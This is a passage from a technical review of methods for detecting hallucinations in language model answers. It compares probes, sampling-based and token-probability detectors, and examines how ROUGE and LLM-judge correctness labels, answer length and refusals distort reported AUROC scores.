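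Some of the datasets have further problems. The synthetic one contains 400 items based on only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so facts recur, and the random split can put the same fact in both training and test data. A probe could reach an AUROC of 1.000 partly by memorising answers. The probes reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval, but language models wrote its hallucinated answers, which may differ from the correct ones in style or length. A simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention over the text reached 0.87 to 0.94 on the same dataset. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on relevant parts of the supplied passage when the passage supports the answer, but such an early signal could also reflect surface differences.

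Reporting the best layer for each dataset slightly inflates the scores, since each test set had only about 80 items. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common misconceptions, was the hardest dataset for the probes, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925. These scores are still high, but they do not show that probes beat sampling on answers the models write themselves.

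### Errors from stored associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested probes on models' own answers. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, which can produce errors as well as correct answers. In their example, a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago can help a model complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it can also lead the model to name Chicago as his birthplace. They call this error an *associated hallucination*. An *unassociated hallucination* does not rely on such a link, as when a model has no stored knowledge of a person called Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace.

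The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, a public database. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name, which stops later tokens from using information about that person, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the answer as an associated hallucination. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

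They then trained and tested separate probes for each kind of error, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, along with three scores that do not use hidden states.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
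| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Consistency of five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A person's popularity alone predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, without using the model. A probe could therefore get a high AUROC on these errors largely by detecting whether a person is obscure. This shortcut does not help with associated errors, which made up 29% of all errors for the most popular people and about 1% for the least popular.

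One objection is that the classification is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so it is unsurprising that attention to the name is similar in these errors and in correct answers. They acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token instead. The study also covers only four kinds of facts about people.

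Hidden states may still contain some information about truth beyond recall. On associated errors, the best probe reached 0.69, while the answer's probability performed at chance. The probe is too weak to rely on here, but the gap suggests that it uses something other than token-level confidence.

The two studies are compatible if the probes mainly detect conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. "The capital of France is Berlin" conflicts with what most models have learned, whereas an associated hallucination comes from what the model has learned. Such a probe would accept "Sydney" from the model in case B, and might flag "Canberra" if someone supplied it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

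### Transfer to new questions

A probe is most useful where nobody has labelled answers, so it has to work on questions unlike those in its training data. Kossen and colleagues tested this by training probes on all but one of their datasets and evaluating them on the one left out. They compared their semantic entropy probes with otherwise identical probes trained on correctness labels. The two kinds were about equally good at finding wrong answers on familiar datasets, but on new ones the semantic entropy probes' average AUROC was 2.2 to 10.5 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

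Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so hidden states may represent it more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. Probes trained on correctness may also learn features specific to a dataset, such as which subjects the model answers well. The findings on popularity suggest, for example, that a probe could learn to flag obscure people, which would be of little use on questions about famous ones.

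Probes trained on labels can still transfer if the training data is varied enough. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, while probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long text. Their probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training covered only entities. Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same dataset, so the near-perfect AUROCs don't measure transfer.

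Transfer can also fail between kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to associated errors.

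### What labelled errors change in theory

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector can succeed if it learns only from true statements. Let $K$ be the set of all true statements and $G$ the set of statements a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector has a list of candidates for $K$ but is not told which one is correct. It receives the statements in $K$ one at a time, so that each eventually appears, and can check whether any given statement is in $G$. After each step it gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

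They prove that this is possible only if a learner could work out from the same examples which world is real. A classic result by Dana Angluin shows that few collections of worlds allow this.

For example, suppose that only statements 1 to $n$ are true in world $n$, that every statement is true in one further world, and that the language model produces every statement. An adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses "hallucinates", which it must eventually do because world 1 might be the real one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector makes the same guess, and continues like this forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector guesses "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

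Karbasi and colleagues are wrong that no detector can succeed in their example, where world $i$ consists of all multiples of $i$. The smallest number in world $i$ is $i$ itself, which must eventually appear, so a detector can identify the world by taking the smallest number that has appeared so far. The paper's mistake does not affect the theorem.

Hallucination detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector can guess "hallucinates" as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the language model can produce. Such a statement must eventually appear if the model hallucinates, and none can appear if it doesn't, so the detector never raises a false alarm.

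Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training detectors on errors labelled by experts. The support for probes is limited because the successful detector only looks up statements that already have labels, whereas a probe must judge new ones. The theorem also sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs, and it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not which of its answers are wrong. The negative result doesn't rule out EigenScore or semantic entropy probes either, since they can be useful without being right every time.

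## How correctness labels change the results

AUROC depends on correctness labels, which researchers rarely assign by hand because a test can involve thousands of answers. Instead, a program usually compares each answer with a reference answer, and its mistakes can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

### Word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges

Many studies label answers with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures originally meant for grading summaries. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall $R$. The two combine into an F1 score:

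$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An answer counts as right if its F1 score reaches a threshold. With the one-word reference "Canberra", the choice of threshold decides the label of two correct answers:

| Answer | F1 | Label at 0.1 | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.00 | Right | Right | Right |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.40 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
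| Sydney | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

According to a survey of methods by Santilli and colleagues, the studies that introduced semantic entropy, SentSAR and EigenScore all set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.5, while other papers tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

Word overlap can also make a wrong answer look right. If the reference were the full sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would score 0.83. Using recall alone removes the penalty for long answers, but then "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" counts as right when the reference is "Canberra".

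Some labels are wrong because of the software. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of two other overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words (ROUGE-2) or four words (BLEU). With a one-word reference, every answer is therefore labelled wrong, even an exact match.

Embedding methods measure how similar the answer's vector is to the reference's, which helps with synonyms but still requires a similarity threshold. An LLM judge takes the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. Researchers increasingly prefer judges. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o for its labels on the grounds that string matching is unreliable.

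### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli and colleagues separate label errors that are unrelated to the detector's score from errors that are correlated with it. Let $A$ be the detector's true AUROC. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled wrong are really right. The measured AUROC compares answers labelled wrong with answers labelled right, and these pairs are of four kinds:

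| Labelled wrong, but really | Labelled right, but really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | $(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)$ | $A$ |
| Right | Right | $\beta(1-\alpha)$ | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | $(1-\beta)\alpha$ | ½ |
| Right | Wrong | $\beta\alpha$ | $1-A$ |

The last column assumes that label errors are unrelated to the score and that scores never tie. If both answers are really right, or both really wrong, neither is more likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

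$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Every detector's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays the same on average as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Only the ranking is unbiased in this case, although Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC itself "unbiased".

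Ielanskyi and colleagues reach the same result for labels that flip at random with probability $p$, where the measured AUROC is $A(1-2p) + p$. Their formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Random flips lower the measured AUROC far more when wrong answers are rare. If only 5% of answers are wrong and 10% of labels flip, about 68% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.59.

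The last column of the table no longer holds when label errors are correlated with the score. AUROC rises if wrong answers tend to be labelled correct when the detector gives them low uncertainty, or if right answers tend to be labelled incorrect when it gives them high uncertainty. It falls if the errors follow the opposite pattern. The detector normally has no access to the labels, and the labelling program has no access to the scores, so the correlation must come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Length is one such cause. Rare words may be another, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

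### How length can make a useless detector look good

Suppose a "detector" simply counts the words in an answer. It has to judge eight answers to different questions, each with a one-word reference. The right answers contain the reference word once, and the wrong ones do not contain it at all. A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 produces these labels:

| Answers | Lengths in words | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
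| Right and short | 1, 2 | 1.00, 0.67 | Right |
| Right and long | 7, 8 | 0.25, 0.22 | Wrong |
| Wrong | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0 | Wrong |

Right and wrong answers have the same lengths, so the true AUROC of the word count is 0.5. With the ROUGE labels it is 0.83, because both mislabelled answers are long. If the two label errors fell on right answers at random, the average AUROC would still be 0.5.

A detector with the opposite bias, which gives longer answers lower scores, is just as useless but gets a measured AUROC of 0.17. A perfect detector gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one. With the ROUGE labels, its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83, the same as the word count's, because it gives 0 to the two right answers that are labelled wrong.

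### Comparing labelling methods with people

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They evaluated eight detectors with seven labelling methods on four question sets, using answers from Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B. The prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, which made the answers longer than the typical reference answer. The choice of labelling method changed both the detectors' AUROCs and their ranking.

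To find out which labels to trust, the researchers collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers by Qwen, 150 from each of three question sets. The raters judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge. Their ratings agreed best with those of Qwen2.5 72B with a prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. These three methods also ranked the detectors in similar orders.

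Most of the other overlap and embedding methods agreed poorly with people, and the best threshold varied between question sets. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers. Simple counts of tokens or characters competed well with real detectors under these labels, but came last under the two judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and probes changed the most. A probe trained on faulty labels can also learn to predict the labelling method's mistakes.

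Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings again before using it on a new task, because the ratings they have cover only short factual questions and one answering model.

### The same detectors under ROUGE and a judge

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues applied ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and a GPT-4o mini judge to the same answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, without worked examples in the prompt:

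| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Under ROUGE, answer length scores higher than every detector in the table. The paper reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but that figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower value. The ordinary relative drop, from 0.852 to 0.584, is about 31%. Perplexity loses about three quarters of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

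Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 is also odd. The paper reports that Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, with a correlation of −0.42, so labels that mark long answers wrong should have lowered its AUROC, possibly below 0.5. Every detector's AUROC in the paper is at least 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that would have fallen below that. If so, flagging high-perplexity answers as hallucinations would have given an AUROC of 0.148.

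ROUGE inflated only some results. For Llama, the average AUROC of perplexity over the three question sets was 0.715 under ROUGE and 0.725 under the judge. Semantic entropy also barely changed, but EigenScore fell from 0.763 to 0.686. For both models, EigenScore scored higher on average than semantic entropy under ROUGE but lower under the judge. This casts some doubt on EigenScore's lead in the study that introduced it, which used ROUGE and embedding labels. However, that study tested different models.

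The two methods also disagreed about how accurate the models were. Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so at least 31% of its answers were wrong under ROUGE and right under the judge. The most common ROUGE error was rejecting a correct answer for being long. For instance, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" fails against the reference "1813". ROUGE also accepted some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes".

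Repeating text made the distortion worse. When Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, without changing the facts, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Including five worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap between the two kinds of labels for most detectors, probably because the examples led the models to answer in the short style of the references.

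Three annotators also rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Counting wrong answers as positives, the results were:

| Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 |

Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but about 60% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were correct. The paper's discussion contradicts this by describing ROUGE's precision as high, but the abstract of the published version agrees with the table.

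The researchers chose cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so these figures do not measure accuracy on typical answers. An appendix implies that the whole sample consisted of such conflicts, but this cannot be correct. If it were, exactly one of the two methods would have caught each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 1, which they do not.

### When length is a real warning sign

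Length is still somewhat useful even when the labels are better. With worked examples and judge labels, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. This was higher than perplexity (0.635), length-normalised entropy (0.659) and EigenScore (0.694), and close to semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, average length reached 0.721 but scored below all four methods. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model elaborates on its mistake.

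Length can also predict errors because of how researchers define an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores, partly on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in each response. A response counts as hallucinated if it has at least one such passage, so longer responses are more likely to count. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported passage, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would count as hallucinated.

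The actual rates for Llama 2 13B were also 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but within each fifth its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability (CCP) stayed informative within every fifth, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75. For both Llama models, they were near or below chance.

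Exact grading removes the labelling bias but can leave a strong link between output length and correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded mathematics by comparing numbers and multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. Output length alone still reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. A user could reasonably use length as a signal, but a more complicated detector should have to outperform it.

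Researchers can control for length by matching right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this for answers based on supplied passages. After matching, length alone predicts correctness with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead measures how strongly its confidence score correlates with length after controlling for correctness. On one question set, the correlation shrank to nearly zero, from about −0.14 to −0.03, but on TriviaQA a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two models.

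### Choosing labels that favour a detector

If labels change the ranking, a researcher can choose labels that favour a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately selected, for each detector, the labelling method and settings that gave it the best results, then counted how often it ranked among the top three. They compared this with the average result over several judges.

| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable labels |
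|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

A researcher could get a similar advantage unintentionally by trying several thresholds and reporting the one that "worked". Committing to a labelling method before looking at the detectors' results would prevent this.

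Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges, with different models and prompts, and averaging the AUROCs that their labels produce. With one judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, enough to change many rankings. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. All the judging in their study cost around $40.

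Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the result more stable but leaves it biased towards 0.5. Suppose half the answers are wrong and five judges each independently mislabel 10% of all answers. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets about 0.74 from each judge, so the average is also about 0.74. Taking the majority label for each answer first would reduce the label errors to about 1% and give an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.80. Neither approach removes a bias that all the judges share. The halved spread is not evidence against such a bias, because the researchers simulated panels by drawing judges at random, and averaging four independent draws always halves the spread.

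Their other proposals avoid judging factual answers:

- **Tasks with exact checks.** Unit tests can check code, and a program can check whether a text follows rules such as a required word count. Detectors that work on these tasks may still fail on factual questions.
- **Damaged or unanswerable inputs.** The researchers shuffle words in a passage and test whether uncertainty rises with the amount of shuffling, or test whether it is higher for questions that have no answer.
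- **Elo ratings.** As in chess, two detectors "play" on a randomly chosen combination of model and dataset, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. This summarises many experiments but cannot correct biased labels within them.

### What LLM judges get wrong

Judges vary in how often they agree with people. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers about images. The judge in Janiak and colleagues' study did worse on answers chosen for being contentious, where about a quarter of its "wrong" labels were mistaken. A judge's errors can therefore be concentrated in difficult cases, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

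A judge's label can also change with the prompt or from one run to the next. On the rule-based writing task, Ielanskyi and colleagues' judges did poorly unless the prompt explained that the reference was one of many acceptable answers. The reference answer is sometimes wrong. Of the 15 TriviaQA questions with the greatest disagreement between judges, most had obvious problems. One asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its reference was "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat".

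Santilli and colleagues are more concerned about using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector. Suppose the model that clusters samples for semantic entropy merges "brain" with "central nervous system", as in Farquhar and colleagues' example. Samples split between the two then get an entropy of 0. If the reference is "brain", the same model, acting as the judge, marks "central nervous system" correct, and the AUROC doesn't reflect the detector's failure. A judge from another model family might catch the error. Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because judges rarely make such errors.

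Judges may also have a length bias. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an outside judge's errors correlated with text length at 0.17. But that judge was acting as a detector, which is a harder task than comparing an answer with a reference.

Replacing the judge does not always change how detectors compare. Agnimo and colleagues relabelled three tasks with a second model. On the two tasks with short judgements, the new labels largely agreed with the old ones. On long answers, the new judge found fewer hallucinations, but the comparison between detectors hardly changed because both judges ranked the answers in a similar order.

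### Counting refusals

A refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is not a false statement, but a judge that only checks whether an answer matches the reference will mark it wrong. Janiak and colleagues used a judge that labelled refusals separately, but they then counted those refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included worked examples, and these refusals made up about 27% of its supposed hallucinations.

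If refusals are a share $r$ of the answers labelled wrong, AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-r)\,A_{\text{false answers}} + r\,A_{\text{refusals}}$$

where each $A$ compares one kind of answer with the correct ones. Take $r = 0.27$ and a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on false answers. If every refusal scores higher than every correct answer, the overall AUROC rises to 0.85. If the model refuses in every sample, semantic entropy is 0 for all the refusals. Should half of the correct answers also score 0, the AUROC for refusals would be 0.25 and the overall figure would fall to 0.65.

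Refusals could also partly explain why length performed well in Janiak and colleagues' tests. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, and a polite refusal is much longer than a one-word answer. They did not report the length baselines without refusals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Li and colleagues leave refusals out, which keeps the test focused on false answers but changes which questions it includes. If a model refuses whenever it is uncertain, the remaining answers are mostly confident, and some of them are wrong. Another model might guess on the questions the first one refused and make errors that are easy to detect. The first model's detector could then have a lower AUROC even though its users see fewer false answers. Reporting the share of questions answered, as Althoubi does beside every accuracy figure, makes the difference in refusals visible.

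Agnimo and colleagues drop refusals from a test of short factual answers, but count them as correct in a test about things that do not exist, where refusing is the right response. Ten identical refusals to a question therefore have no effect on the AUROC in the first test, but improve it in the second because low uncertainty accompanies a correct response. Under Janiak and colleagues' rule, the same ten refusals would count as a hallucination that semantic entropy had missed.

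## The detectors compared across tasks and models

Researchers who introduce a detector usually choose their own models, questions and labels, so two published AUROCs can differ for reasons unrelated to the detectors. Running many detectors on the same answers removes most of these differences in setup. The comparisons below mainly cover open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, and three commercial OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4.

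### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet (Li et al.) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each model also generated five samples per question at temperature 1, and all the sampling detectors used these same samples. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references. Li and colleagues excluded abstentions, trained the probes on 60% of each dataset and tested on a separate 20%.

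The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, averaged over the four models. The last column comes from a separate timing test with Llama 3.2 3B.

| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Mathematics | Agent task | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT (inference variant) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 441 |
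| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 444 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 5 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 84 |

Self-evaluation is a version of P(True) in which the model can write a short assessment before its verdict. MIND is a probe that takes as input the hidden state of the answer's last token and the average hidden state over all the answer's tokens. In the agent task, the model has to choose a software tool and write the exact command that calls it.

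The two probes came first or close to first on every task. Summaries were hard for all 16 detectors, and none averaged above 0.66 on them. The order was similar on seven datasets answered by the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, where MIND averaged 0.80, SAPLMA 0.76, perplexity 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.62.

These numbers somewhat overstate how well weak detectors perform. Li and colleagues used the test set to choose whether high or low scores from each detector indicate a wrong answer, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.40 appears as 0.60. One coding dataset had only 33 test answers. If a third of them were wrong, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 under this rule instead of 0.50.

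The rule also hides reversals, which would mislead a user without labels to check against. *HalluScan* tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the six, including semantic entropy, tended to give higher scores to correct answers. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.69. But that figure pools three subject areas whose hallucination rates differ by a factor of up to 37, so it could partly reflect how well the scores separate the subjects.

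Some entries in OpenHalDet are also suspicious. For Qwen3 8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have exactly the same AUROC on 13 of the 17 datasets, although entropy should be computed from the five samples and perplexity from only the main answer. HaloScope, another method based on hidden states, has identical AUROCs for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets. Small differences between detectors in this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

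### Access, training and robustness

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.66 for black-box, grey-box and white-box detectors alike.

Most of the white-box detectors also learned from labelled answers, so those averages do not isolate the effect of access to a model's internals. EigenScore, a white-box detector that needs no training, averaged 0.62 over all datasets and the four main models, below perplexity at 0.68 and a simple measure of word overlap between samples at 0.65. SAPLMA and MIND's lead therefore seems to depend on training as well as access. The benchmark trained MIND and the semantic entropy probe on correctness labels, which neither method originally used. But training on labels does not guarantee a high score, since one supervised probe,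 which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, averaged only 0.59.

These scores do not measure transfer to new questions, because each probe's training and test answers came from the same dataset. Performance also depends on which model wrote the answers. On question answering, the semantic entropy probe scored 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 for Qwen3 8B. On the agent task, perplexity scored 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B, and self-evaluation ranged from 0.60 to 0.79.

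The trained and untrained methods differed most clearly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The untrained methods, perplexity and semantic entropy, scored 0.56 to 0.69 and 0.54 to 0.60 there, while the trained method, SAPLMA, scored 0.75 to 0.86. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% confidence intervals of perplexity (0.46 to 0.64) and SAPLMA (0.68 to 0.82) do not overlap, even though the test set had only 154 answers. Other differences are much less certain. On the coding dataset, which had 33 answers, the interval for perplexity runs from 0.30 to 0.77.

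### What the scores cost

Generating the samples takes up nearly all of a sampling detector's running time. In the timing test, the word-overlap measure took 435 seconds per 100 answers and semantic entropy took 444, so comparing meanings added only about nine seconds. Semantic entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity. The five samples added about 224 tokens per answer, compared with 68 for self-evaluation and 3 for prompting the model for a numerical confidence score.

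An application that already draws several samples, for example to take a majority vote, would need only the small amount of remaining computation. Some of the listed times are also incomplete. SentSAR is listed at 5 seconds but needs the same five samples, so that figure must leave out the sampling. The times for probes leave out the work of labelling their training answers.

SAPLMA's need for labeled training data may be the larger burden. The timing test used at most 100 answers per dataset, which leaves about 60 for training. SAPLMA's AUROC averaged 0.58 across the four datasets in that test, compared with 0.72 on the same datasets in the main benchmark. With about 20 test answers per dataset, the drop could partly be chance, but a probe with too little training data would be expected to do worse.

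### Combining tokens and samples on commercial models

Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B using only text and token probabilities. Since a sampling detector has to draw several answers anyway, they also collect the token probabilities of every sample. Their TopK score adds two quantities:

$$\text{TopK} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

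$H_i$ is the average token entropy of sample $i$, computed over the few candidates the interface returns, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the sample's average log-probability. In case C, with one-token answers, the entropy is 0.90 and the variance is 0.32, which gives a score of about 1.2.

CoCoA, an earlier method that they also tested, multiplies the uncertainty $u(a)$ of the answer being judged by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

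$$\text{CoCoA}(a) = u(a) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - g(a, a_i)\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity of two answers. If $u$ is the negative log-probability and different cities have a similarity of 0, then in case C "Canberra" would score 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "Sydney" would score 1.20 × 0.7 = 0.84. In case B the second factor is 0, so CoCoA misses the error whatever the token probabilities are.

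Two other methods need labelled answers. The gated method uses an entropy over meanings when the samples form several clusters, and a classifier trained on token features when they form only one. The stacked method uses the same classifier for all questions and gives it both token and semantic features. The researchers trained these classifiers on one part of a dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset.

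The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. CoCoA and the stacked classifier have several versions, and the table shows one of each.

| Task | Items | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 198 | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 171 | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
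| Questions combining several facts | 199 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Questions about a short passage | 200 | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Question sets about long documents | 30 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy performed at or near chance on four of the seven tasks. TopK did well even though GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token. With a single candidate, TopK's entropy term is zero, so its score measured only how much the average log-probability varied between samples.

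TopK does not work equally well for every model. On the passage questions, it reached 0.745 for GPT-5.4 but 0.451 for GPT-4.1-mini. The stacked classifier did better for GPT-4.1-mini, at about 0.76, but its most informative feature on these questions was often answer length, which may reflect the short format of the expected answers more than the model's uncertainty.

A stacked classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, including one tie with CoCoA, and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. This comparison slightly favours the stacked method, because Pawar and colleagues tried three versions of it and only one of TopK.

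The datasets are too small to rank methods with such close scores. On every dataset, the confidence interval of the leading method overlapped that of at least one competitor. Larger gaps are more credible. On the finance and law questions with GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the intervals for TopK (0.66 to 0.81) and semantic entropy (0.42 to 0.59) did not overlap.

The confidence intervals also don't capture the variation between sets of generated answers. Pawar and colleagues generated a second set with GPT-4.1-mini, in a text-only configuration. On the financial summaries, TopK's AUROC fell from 0.61 in the first run to 0.31 in the second, and CoCoA's fell from 0.51 to 0.33. A user who chose TopK based on the first run would have had a detector that performed worse than chance in the second.

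Results for GPT-5.4 may not hold for later models. They also may not hold for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on, because the researchers presumably had to turn it off to get token probabilities.

### Detection within a false-alarm budget

In Pawar and colleagues' tests, TopK was the best method for the ambiguous questions when the permitted FPR was 1% to 3%, and CoCoA was best at higher limits. At these strict limits, TopK also caught the most hallucinations on the questions combining several facts. The stacked classifier led on the finance, law and passage questions, and the gated method led on the cheques.

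Relaxing the limit from 5% to 15% caught substantially more errors on the finance and law questions, the passage questions and the cheques. It made little difference on the financial summaries and long documents, where users would mainly have got more false alarms.

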